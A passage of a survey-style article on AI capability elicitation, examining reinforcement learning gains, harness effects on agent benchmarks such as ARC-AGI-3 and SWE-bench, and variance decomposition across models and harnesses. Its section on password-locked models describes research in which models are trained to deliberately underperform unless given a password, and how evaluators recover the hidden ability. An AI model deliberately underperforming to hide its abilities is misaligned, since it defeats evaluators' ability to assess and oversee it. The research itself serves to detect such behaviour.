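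A more fundamental reply is to question what should count as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model has learned no new step, but it can now be expected to solve in several tries a problem that it almost never solved before.

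To test this, they trained models from three families only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems that needed two to five operations. The models could then solve problems they had failed in every earlier attempt. The success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Some individual skills also got worse, because training maximises the average reward and can lower performance on a few problems while raising it on many others.

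Wang and colleagues treat a model as incapable of a task when it would fail about 128 attempts in a row, which corresponds to a success rate below 2.3%. Their untrained model in the five-step example falls below this line. But with 1,024 attempts, the most that Yue and colleagues used in their experiments, it would have about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether training had given the same model a new ability, because they allow different numbers of attempts.

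Where a safety test should stop depends on the task. If an attacker can easily check each attempt automatically, as with many software exploits, a success rate of one in 400 may be enough. If the attacker gets only one attempt, or cannot recognise a correct answer, training that raises the rate from 0.24% to 17% creates most of the danger, whether or not it taught the model anything new.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do should come from tasks where the model interacts with its surroundings, because extra attempts cannot replace information it never looked up. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool. Some of their questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, require a second search that depends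 on the result of the first. Before this training, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Afterwards it solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one.

Zhai and colleagues present this as a genuine expansion, but the numbers are too small to settle the matter. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance more than one time in five. On 100 mathematics problems not used in training, the same model gained three and lost three. When they analysed the cause, Zhai and colleagues also found that training shifted the model towards strategies it already used, which partly supports Yue and colleagues. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

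Fine-tuning on demonstrations did worse on these questions. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the 100 questions. Nine questions could be solved only by the copy trained with reinforcement learning, and one only by the copy trained on demonstrations, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. So demonstrations do not always widen a model's abilities, even though distillation from R1 did. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to bring out its best performance can instead make it weaker.

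### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

None of these experiments had an independent record of what the base model could do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues created one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They fine-tuned models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

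Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability completely. It could also unlock other abilities, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. A few examples could hardly have taught these skills from nothing, so in these cases training exposed abilities that the weights already held. Reinforcement learning, which needed only a way to score answers and no demonstrations, also often worked but was less reliable. Its lower reliability is a concern for future models whose abilities exceed those of the people who would write the demonstrations.

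Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built models using circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity needed for the task unless the password is present. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, in which the tester alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

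On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. A tester who relied on prompts would have found the multiple-choice ability but missed the circuit-broken models' programming ability, although both were present in the weights. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the most reliable method when testers have the access to do it.

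These experiments are good evidence that a model can score low despite having high ability, which the revealing reading requires. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models. The researchers installed each lock by fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning may undo such a lock more easily than it overcomes whatever limits an ordinary model. A model that underperforms deliberately might also hide its ability in some other way. And when fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, researchers have no password to check whether the model already had the ability.

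### Fine-tuning on one harness's records

Post-training can also tie a model's performance to particular software. Developers of open coding models often fine-tune them on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work, and most public collections of these records come from one harness, OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested how four such models perform in other harnesses. Two were trained on OpenHands records, and two came from other training pipelines. The table shows the share of 500 real software problems that each model solved, along with the scores of the models they were built from.

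| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (starting model) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues highlight the Nebius model, which was trained on OpenHands records and lost 29 points in mini-swe-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that offers only a command line. SWE-Lego's 44-point drop in OpenCode is the largest in the table, but it came from a simple format mismatch. OpenCode could not read SWE-Lego's tool requests, so most of the model's attempts contained no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because of a conflict over the permitted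 length of text, until the researchers found a workaround. Low scores caused by such faults are weak evidence of how well a model can repair software.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the variation, since each starting model's scores differ by fewer points across the harnesses than any fine-tuned model's. But the starting models also had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a lower proportion than any of the three models built from it. Most of the OpenHands scores also come from the models' developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other tests themselves. Much of what the models learned did carry over to other harnesses, since every fine-tuned model beat its starting model in every harness, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

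The researchers suspected that models learn planning habits specific to one harness, such as when to stop exploring the code and start editing it. Their first test left the weights of another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, unchanged and varied only the plan it received in Claude Code. It solved 42.8% of the problems with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the repair began, so the gain reflects extra computation as well as better plans.

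They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful records of planning and repair from Claude Code. With its own plans, the fine-tuned model solved 55.8%, almost as many as the original had solved with plans from a much stronger model. Fine-tuning had put most of the improvement from those outside plans into the model's weights. When both versions wrote their own plans, fine-tuning added 7.6 points in Claude Code, but only 5.2 in mini-swe-agent and 2.0 in OpenCode. Planning may not fully explain these results, because the harnesses also differ in tool formats and memory handling, and the training exposed the model to hundreds of correct repairs.

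In small models, this kind of specialisation can destroy general ability. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares two Qwen coding models with versions fine-tuned for the SWE-agent harness. Each model had to write a missing piece of a program. In the harness, it had ten steps and had to open the file itself.

| Model | In the harness | Without the harness |
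|---|---|---|
| Original, 7 billion parameters | 0.0 | 52.92 |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion | 24.51 | 5.85 |
| Original, 32 billion | 8.59 | 64.07 |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion | 39.62 | 66.57 |

The smaller fine-tuned model is better than the original inside the harness and far worse outside it, so which of the two is more capable depends on whether the harness is used. After fine-tuning, the larger model could work in the harness and performed no worse outside it. Three of the four models, all but the small fine-tuned one, scored higher without the harness, which suggests that the harness made this task harder.

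The choice of harness during training also affects what a model can do on unfamiliar tasks. In one experiment in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning on one category of task. The version trained with a harness that supplied little information succeeded on 47.4% of tasks across all categories, while the version trained with a more informative harness succeeded on 68.5%. In one category that neither version had practised, the success rates were 6.5% and 52.8%. Each version used the same harness in training and testing, so the figures reflect both what it learned and the help it still received from the harness.

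Other researchers try to move a harness's benefit into the weights and then remove the harness. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a model on its own filtered records, though the result depends on the model's size. It also cites work by Yu and colleagues in which imitating a stronger model's behaviour in an optimised harness made performance worse. Where the transfer succeeds, testing the original weights without the harness would have underestimated what somebody could later build from them.

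*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes this interaction by dividing a system's performance into a ceiling, which depends on the harness but not the weights, and a loss from the mismatch between the weights and the harness. Training in a fixed harness reduces only the loss, while a new harness can change both. In one experiment on simple web tasks, a harness that accepted clicks in batches raised the ceiling slightly but increased the loss by about ten times that amount, so the unchanged model did worse. After further training in the new harness, the model outperformed both the original system and a version that had continued training in the old harness. A safety tester who tried the new harness only with the original weights would have rejected it as poor elicitation, although anyone able to fine-tune the model could have used it to get the best result.

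## One model tested under two harnesses in ARC-AGI-3

Many of these training experiments changed both the weights and the harness, which makes the two effects hard to separate. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, allows a cleaner comparison because testers ran the same model on the same games and changed only the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. The results led OpenAI and ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, to disagree publicly about which harness gives the fairer score.

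### How the games and the scoring work

Each game shows a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or reset, but nothing explains the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze in which the player must disarm turrets on the way to a target. In another game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player must plan routes that leave ghosts standing on switches. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without instructions, while every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. Anyone can play 25 of the games, and ARC Prize bases its official scores on a separate set called Semi-Private.

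The score depends on how many actions a player needs, however much computing goes into choosing them. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is h actions and the model uses a, its score for the level is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first three levels of a six-level game scores at most 6/21, or about 29%. If it also used twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it would score about 7%. A low total can therefore result from using too many actions,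 leaving games unfinished or both. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

### What each harness keeps

A game can take hundreds of actions, so a model's progress depends on how much of the earlier play the harness puts back into the prompt. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. It discards the private reasoning the model writes before each action.

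OpenAI examined how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol. After each action, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 40 boards at one character per cell.

The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that developers have designed for their model. For OpenAI's models, it preserves private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts a long history instead of cutting off the beginning as the older method does. Both features are general settings available to any customer, and neither contains information about the games.

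### OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with these two settings on the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, using about a sixth as many output tokens in the second case. With both settings on, it also spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI reported a score only for the two settings together, so the test does not show how much each one contributed.

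GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the Semi-Private games, so this gain should not be measured from it. Because the model did better on the public games than on the Semi-Private ones under the official harness, its 38.3% on the public games probably overstates what it would have scored officially with the new settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores come from different games and different harnesses, so they cannot show which model is better.

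### GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra in September is stronger evidence because it used the Semi-Private games for both harnesses and did not rely on OpenAI to run them. ARC Prize repeated the comparison at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it responds.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
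|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter produced a higher score at a lower cost at every setting. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

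The adapter's benefit ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Standard scores do not rise steadily with effort. Astra scored half as much at low effort as it did with none, and ARC Prize does not explain the drop. Some of the irregularity may be chance. Fox and colleagues averaged five runs of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, in their own harness on the public games, and the result still had a margin of error of 3.5 points either way. ARC Prize's table gives one score per setting, which would be less certain than that average if it came from a single run. Chance could easily explain the differences among the adapter scores, but it is a poor explanation for gaps of 36 points or more between adapter and standard scores at all six settings.

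The adapter scores are also too close to the ceiling to show much about the effect of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about 52% fewer actions per level on average. Most of that margin adds nothing to its score, because a level's score stops rising once a model uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and a game's score cannot exceed 100%. A model that learned the games twice as fast as Astra could score almost the same.

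Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 61.5 points higher with the adapter than in the Standard harness, which complicates OpenAI's explanation of why these settings help. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain would have come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter manages the conversation. Testing each feature separately would settle this.

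The adapter does not make every model as good as Astra. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, on games where it scored higher than on the official set. Astra beat that score in the Standard harness at maximum effort, without either setting. The model therefore makes a large difference under either harness, and retaining reasoning helps only to the extent that the reasoning is useful.

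### A common interface or the developer's own settings

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed this way. Astra's notes show that the harness tests a real skill. The model invented a compact shorthand for each game. One entry recorded the turn number, its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

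ARC Prize had another reason at launch for keeping custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and people can build their own understanding of a task into a harness. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This result is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but a much weaker one against retained reasoning and compaction, which helped Astra on the Semi-Private games without supplying any strategy.

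OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with these settings during training and use them in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a model under conditions that it was not trained for and that most of its users never encounter. It therefore recommends comparing models through evaluations with the settings that best match real use. It also reports earlier cases in which a generic harness caused a surprisingly low score on a public benchmark by dropping the model's reasoning.

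A comparison between developers would then mix the quality of their models with the quality of their memory software. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called this "a potential parity issue" in a reply reported by The Decoder, but accepted it as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. He would allow general settings that are open to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but would still exclude harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

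A shared interface may not be neutral either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, nominally equal rules would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results, each labeled.

The two harnesses measure different things, and the developer's settings are the better starting point for judging whether a model crosses a threshold. An attacker who uses a model through its ordinary service has no reason to switch off its memory. A tester who wants to know the most Astra can do would learn little from its score of 17.5% at low effort in the Standard harness, even though ARC Prize measured it correctly.

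### Scores that mix the harnesses

Comparing two correct scores can still be misleading. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran with different settings, but only weeks earlier it had argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. The table also reports the best score at any effort setting, which is the highest of several nearly equal adapter scores.

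With the Standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, an eightfold difference. In the table, the difference appears to be almost thirteenfold. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage repeated the larger contrast without mentioning the harness. Astra's improvement over the earlier model is very large in either comparison, but it can be attributed to the model alone only when both models use the same harness.

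Newer scores have made this problem more common. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models near or at 100% since September:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
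| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model and does not name the harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results can come from either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches its Provider Adapter result, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the Standard harness. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the gap between Inkling 2 Small and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, comes from the models. The high scores do show that the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems.

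### Adding code and a searchable record

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness Fox and colleagues built at Duke University. PRO-LONG writes every board, action and outcome to a log file, which the model can search with ordinary commands or with programs it writes. Astra made its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, modelled the moving patrols and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

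ARC Prize describes this run without giving a score. It treats results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That makes the run a poor basis for comparing Astra with people, but it is still evidence of what someone could do with the model.

Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 up to 500 actions on each public game, and it averaged 24.0% in a coding harness without the log and 41.2% with it. They then limited the tools the model could use on the log, and found that the log helped little until the model could write programs to analyse it. The model scored 23.1% with only a file reader, 27.2% with text search as well, and 38.3% with Python added.

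GPT-5.5's official score in the Standard harness was 0.4%. The official test used different games, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 0.4% that GPT-5.5 could not learn unfamiliar games. PRO-LONG's benefit probably does not come from hidden solutions to the puzzles, because its instructions are only about 30 lines long and the same design also helped models at NetHack, a dungeon game very different from these puzzles.

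With enough help, older models can approach Astra's scores on the public games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.6% in PRO-LONG with a limit of 2,000 actions per game, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that models of its class score around 20% in ARC Prize's official tests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists a harness called Tycho at 100%. Because harness builders can practise on the public games, these scores are weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar games than ARC Prize's Semi-Private results.

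### How far the result extends

Training may have made the games more familiar to models than they were at launch. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. These results suggest, but do not prove, that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on puzzles of this type. Astra also came out after the format was public. Such training cannot explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because both harnesses used the same weights, but it could make either score a poor guide to how the model learns in other settings.

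Memory should matter more on ARC-AGI-3 than on most benchmarks, because a player learns the rules only by trying things and remembering what happened. Even so, the benefit of the log varies between games. Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did well without it on games where the current board largely reveals the rules. In a maze where the player controls two blocks at once, the log raised the model's average from 34.2% to 100%. ARC Prize adds that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world work.

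So researchers can't use the 36-point gap on these games to estimate what the same two settings would add in programming or hacking, where a model can often recover lost information by reopening a file. They have to vary both the model and the harness across many kinds of task to find out how common such gaps are.

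## Experiments that vary both model and harness

Testing one model in two harnesses does not show whether other models would have the same gap in scores. To find out, researchers use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. The results differ widely. In one experiment, scores varied almost eight times as much between harnesses as between models. In another, the harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in results. Much of this disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose and how they divided up the variation.

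### How a crossed design divides the variation

Suppose a tester runs two models in two harnesses and gets these scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Average | 60 | 66 | 63 |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split each score in such a table into five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance

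A model's effect is its own average minus the overall average, so it is −8 for model A and +8 for model B. The harness effects, calculated the same way, are −3 for harness 1 and +3 for harness 2. These effects alone would give model A a score of 63 − 8 − 3 = 52 in harness 1. It scored 50, so the interaction in that cell is −2. The interaction in each of the other three cells is either +2 or −2. The interaction exists because harness 2 adds ten points to model A but only two to model B.

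To compare the parts, the tester squares each effect and adds the squares over the four cells. This gives 4 × 8² = 256 for the model, 4 × 3² = 36 for the harness and 4 × 2² = 16 for the interaction, for a total of 308. The model accounts for about 83% of the variation, and the harness and interaction together account for about 17%. Wang and colleagues call this second figure the harness share, because it would be zero if changing the harness never changed a score.

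If each model-harness pair runs only once, the tester can't tell interaction from chance. Suppose each pair runs twice and the two scores fall one point either side of the figure in the table, such as 49 and 51 for model A in harness 1. There are now eight scores, so the first three sums double to 512, 72 and 32, and chance adds a sum of 8 × 1² = 8. With that much variation, chance alone would contribute only about 2 to the interaction's sum, so an interaction of 32 is probably real.

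These percentages apply only to the models and harnesses in the experiment. If the tester adds a weak third model that scores 20 in both harnesses, the harness share falls from 17% to about 2%, although the harnesses help models A and B as much as before. Choosing models of similar strength and harnesses of very different quality raises the harness share.

### Experiments with large harness effects

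Zhang, Xu and colleagues made that second choice. They argue that when frontier models of similar ability work on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. To test this, they took three models with similar positions on a coding leaderboard and built three harnesses of increasing quality. The minimal harness did not compress the history or retry failed tool calls. The full one did both, checked every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to a saved state. They ran each model with each harness twice on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software faults.

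| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

On average, the variance between harnesses for one model was 7.8 times the variance between models in one harness. The method of the worked example attributes about 88% of the variation in this table to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% or 10% to their interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not claim that the ratio holds everywhere, and their selection of models and harnesses made a high ratio likely. Their result shows that a thorough harness can add 8.5 to 13 points to a frontier model's score compared with a bare harness.

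They also found that two models swapped rank in six of nine comparisons when the harness changed. Three of those swaps depend on a half-point lead, which on 100 problems could easily disappear in another run.

Larger gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models on nine benchmarks. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified Mini, contains 50 software problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in SWE-Agent, a harness for software repair, and 34% in the general-purpose HAL Generalist. With the same switch, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap is 17 of the 50 problems, far more than chance would normally produce.

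The HAL gaps are good evidence that a poorly suited harness can hide much of what a model can do, but weak evidence of how large the effect typically is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's data and found 24 models on this benchmark but only 26 pairs of model and harness, so hardly any of the models had run in both harnesses.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covered many more model-harness pairs, testing ten models in seven existing harnesses on 274 tasks, such as updating business records and preparing reports. Programs checked separate parts of each finished product and gave partial credit. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a difference of 39.2 points.

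Qwen3.8-27B has a large influence on the overall result. In Yao and colleagues' table of average scores, the harness and its interaction with the model together account for about 49% of the variation, but about 29% if Qwen is excluded. Each combination ran only once, so both percentages partly reflect chance. Qwen scored poorly only with Goose and Nanobot, and its scores with the other five harnesses were between 58.3 and 65.1. In the runs that Yao and colleagues examined closely, Qwen had difficulty selecting tools and did not always resume the task after correcting a faulty tool call.

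The harness mattered more for finishing a task completely than for the average score. With GLM-5.3, the average scores of OpenCode and Codex differed by 1.7 points, but OpenCode's share of perfect results was 13.5 points higher. Leaving out an attachment lowers a partial-credit score only slightly but still makes the work incomplete. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some of the tasks and tested the choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of perfect results by about 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by at most 0.14. Most of the differences between harnesses were therefore either common to all models or too unstable to help in choosing a harness for each one.

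Wang and colleagues tested five openly available models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. They ran every model-harness pair three times on each task, for a total of 8,025 attempts, so that they could separate chance from interactions between model and harness. All attempts used the same computing setup and had a one-hour limit. The harness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results.

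The size of the effect depended on the task. On questions that required finding facts in patient histories too long for its context window, Gemma4-26B averaged 0.49 out of 1 in ZeroClaw and 0.77 in Codex, a difference several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. On a set of long clinical data tasks, the same model scored 0.01 or less in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex. When a task is far beyond a model, changing the harness makes no visible difference. Wang and colleagues also found that harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in the quality of their answers to the same questions.

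### Experiments with small harness effects

The largest experiment found that the model mattered much more than the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each, which cost more than $300,000. Every model ran in Terminus-2, a harness that works with models from any developer, and in its own developer's harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated a gap of 0.451 between the strongest and weakest models, on a scale from 0 to 1. That was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses, which was 0.087.

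This ratio also depends on which models were selected. They ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5 nano, a much smaller and cheaper model, and wide differences in strength increase the model's share. The analysis also gave each harness one average effect, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another could appear to have no effect. Finally, the experiment didn't test every model with every harness. Claude Code ran only Claude models, so we can't separate its general quality from how well it suits Claude.

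The same project produced Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks chosen from these benchmarks and checked by people. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of them in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a difference of seven tasks in a single run. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better in their developers' harnesses, by four tasks and two. Six other models ran in both Claude Code and Terminus-2, and no model's two scores differed by more than two tasks. Terminus-2 offers only a command line, with no built-in tools for images or the web, and 42% of its attempts ran out of time, compared with 26% in the developers' harnesses and Claude Code.

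*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest effect of the harness. Three models were run in three harnesses on 642 software problems. The harness explained 0.29% of the variation in whether attempts succeeded, the model 2.65%, their interaction 0.36% and the problem itself 31.7%. The remaining 65.0% came from other differences between individual attempts.

The 0.3% harness effect that Dan and colleagues found and the quarter that Wang and colleagues found are shares of different totals. Wang and colleagues divided up the variation in average scores, and averaging removes most of the luck of single attempts and all of the difference between easy and hard tasks. Dan and colleagues divided up the variation in single successes and failures, which includes both. Without those two parts, 3.30 percentage points remain, and the harness and interaction account for 0.65 of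 them, or about 20%, which is close to the result from Wang and colleagues.

The model's 2.65% also looks tiny on this scale, yet nobody would conclude from it that the three models are equally good:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The first two models solved nearly everything, which left little room for a better harness to help. Inkling, the weakest, varied by 7.5 points.

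### Whether different harnesses rank models alike

People often use a benchmark to decide which model is better, and for that purpose a harness that adds five points to every model does no harm. The trouble comes from interaction, which can change the order. Hardy and colleagues measured how far two harnesses would agree about the order of the same models on the same tasks. For a benchmark with n tasks, their measure is

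agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + I + R/n)

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, and T is the variance that arises because some models are better suited to certain tasks. Both carry over when the harness changes. I is the variance that arises because some models are better suited to certain harnesses, and R is the variation left over in single attempts. A value near 1 means that any two harnesses would rank the models almost identically, and a value near 0 means that the ranking under one harness would hardly predict the ranking under another.

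Across HAL's nine benchmarks, agreement ranged from 0.151 (plausible range 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming. These estimates are rough because few models ran in several harnesses, but the two ranges do not overlap, so the type of benchmark seems to matter.

Adding tasks does little to solve this problem. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

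M / (M + I/h)

where h is the number of harnesses. If M is 4 and I is 1, the limit is 0.80 with one harness and about 0.94 with four. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of a ranking of models ran from 0.148 to 0.841, while for complete systems it ran from 0.935 to 0.994. The same leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which system to use and a poor guide to which model is better.

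### Reruns as a control

A difference in scores between two harnesses is informative only if it is larger than the difference between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues repeated unchanged setups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many published differences between harnesses are no larger than that, and most come from single runs.

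Liu and Han therefore used reruns as their standard of comparison. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses. One, mini-SWE-agent, is a command-line harness. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add tools for reading and editing files, much longer instructions and automatic compaction of the history. The tasks were 492 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which they divided into the 45 hardest and the other 447. They blocked internet access during every attempt, because in early trials the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

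Four models ran on the larger set. Where a cell has two figures, the second is a rerun.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 problems) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
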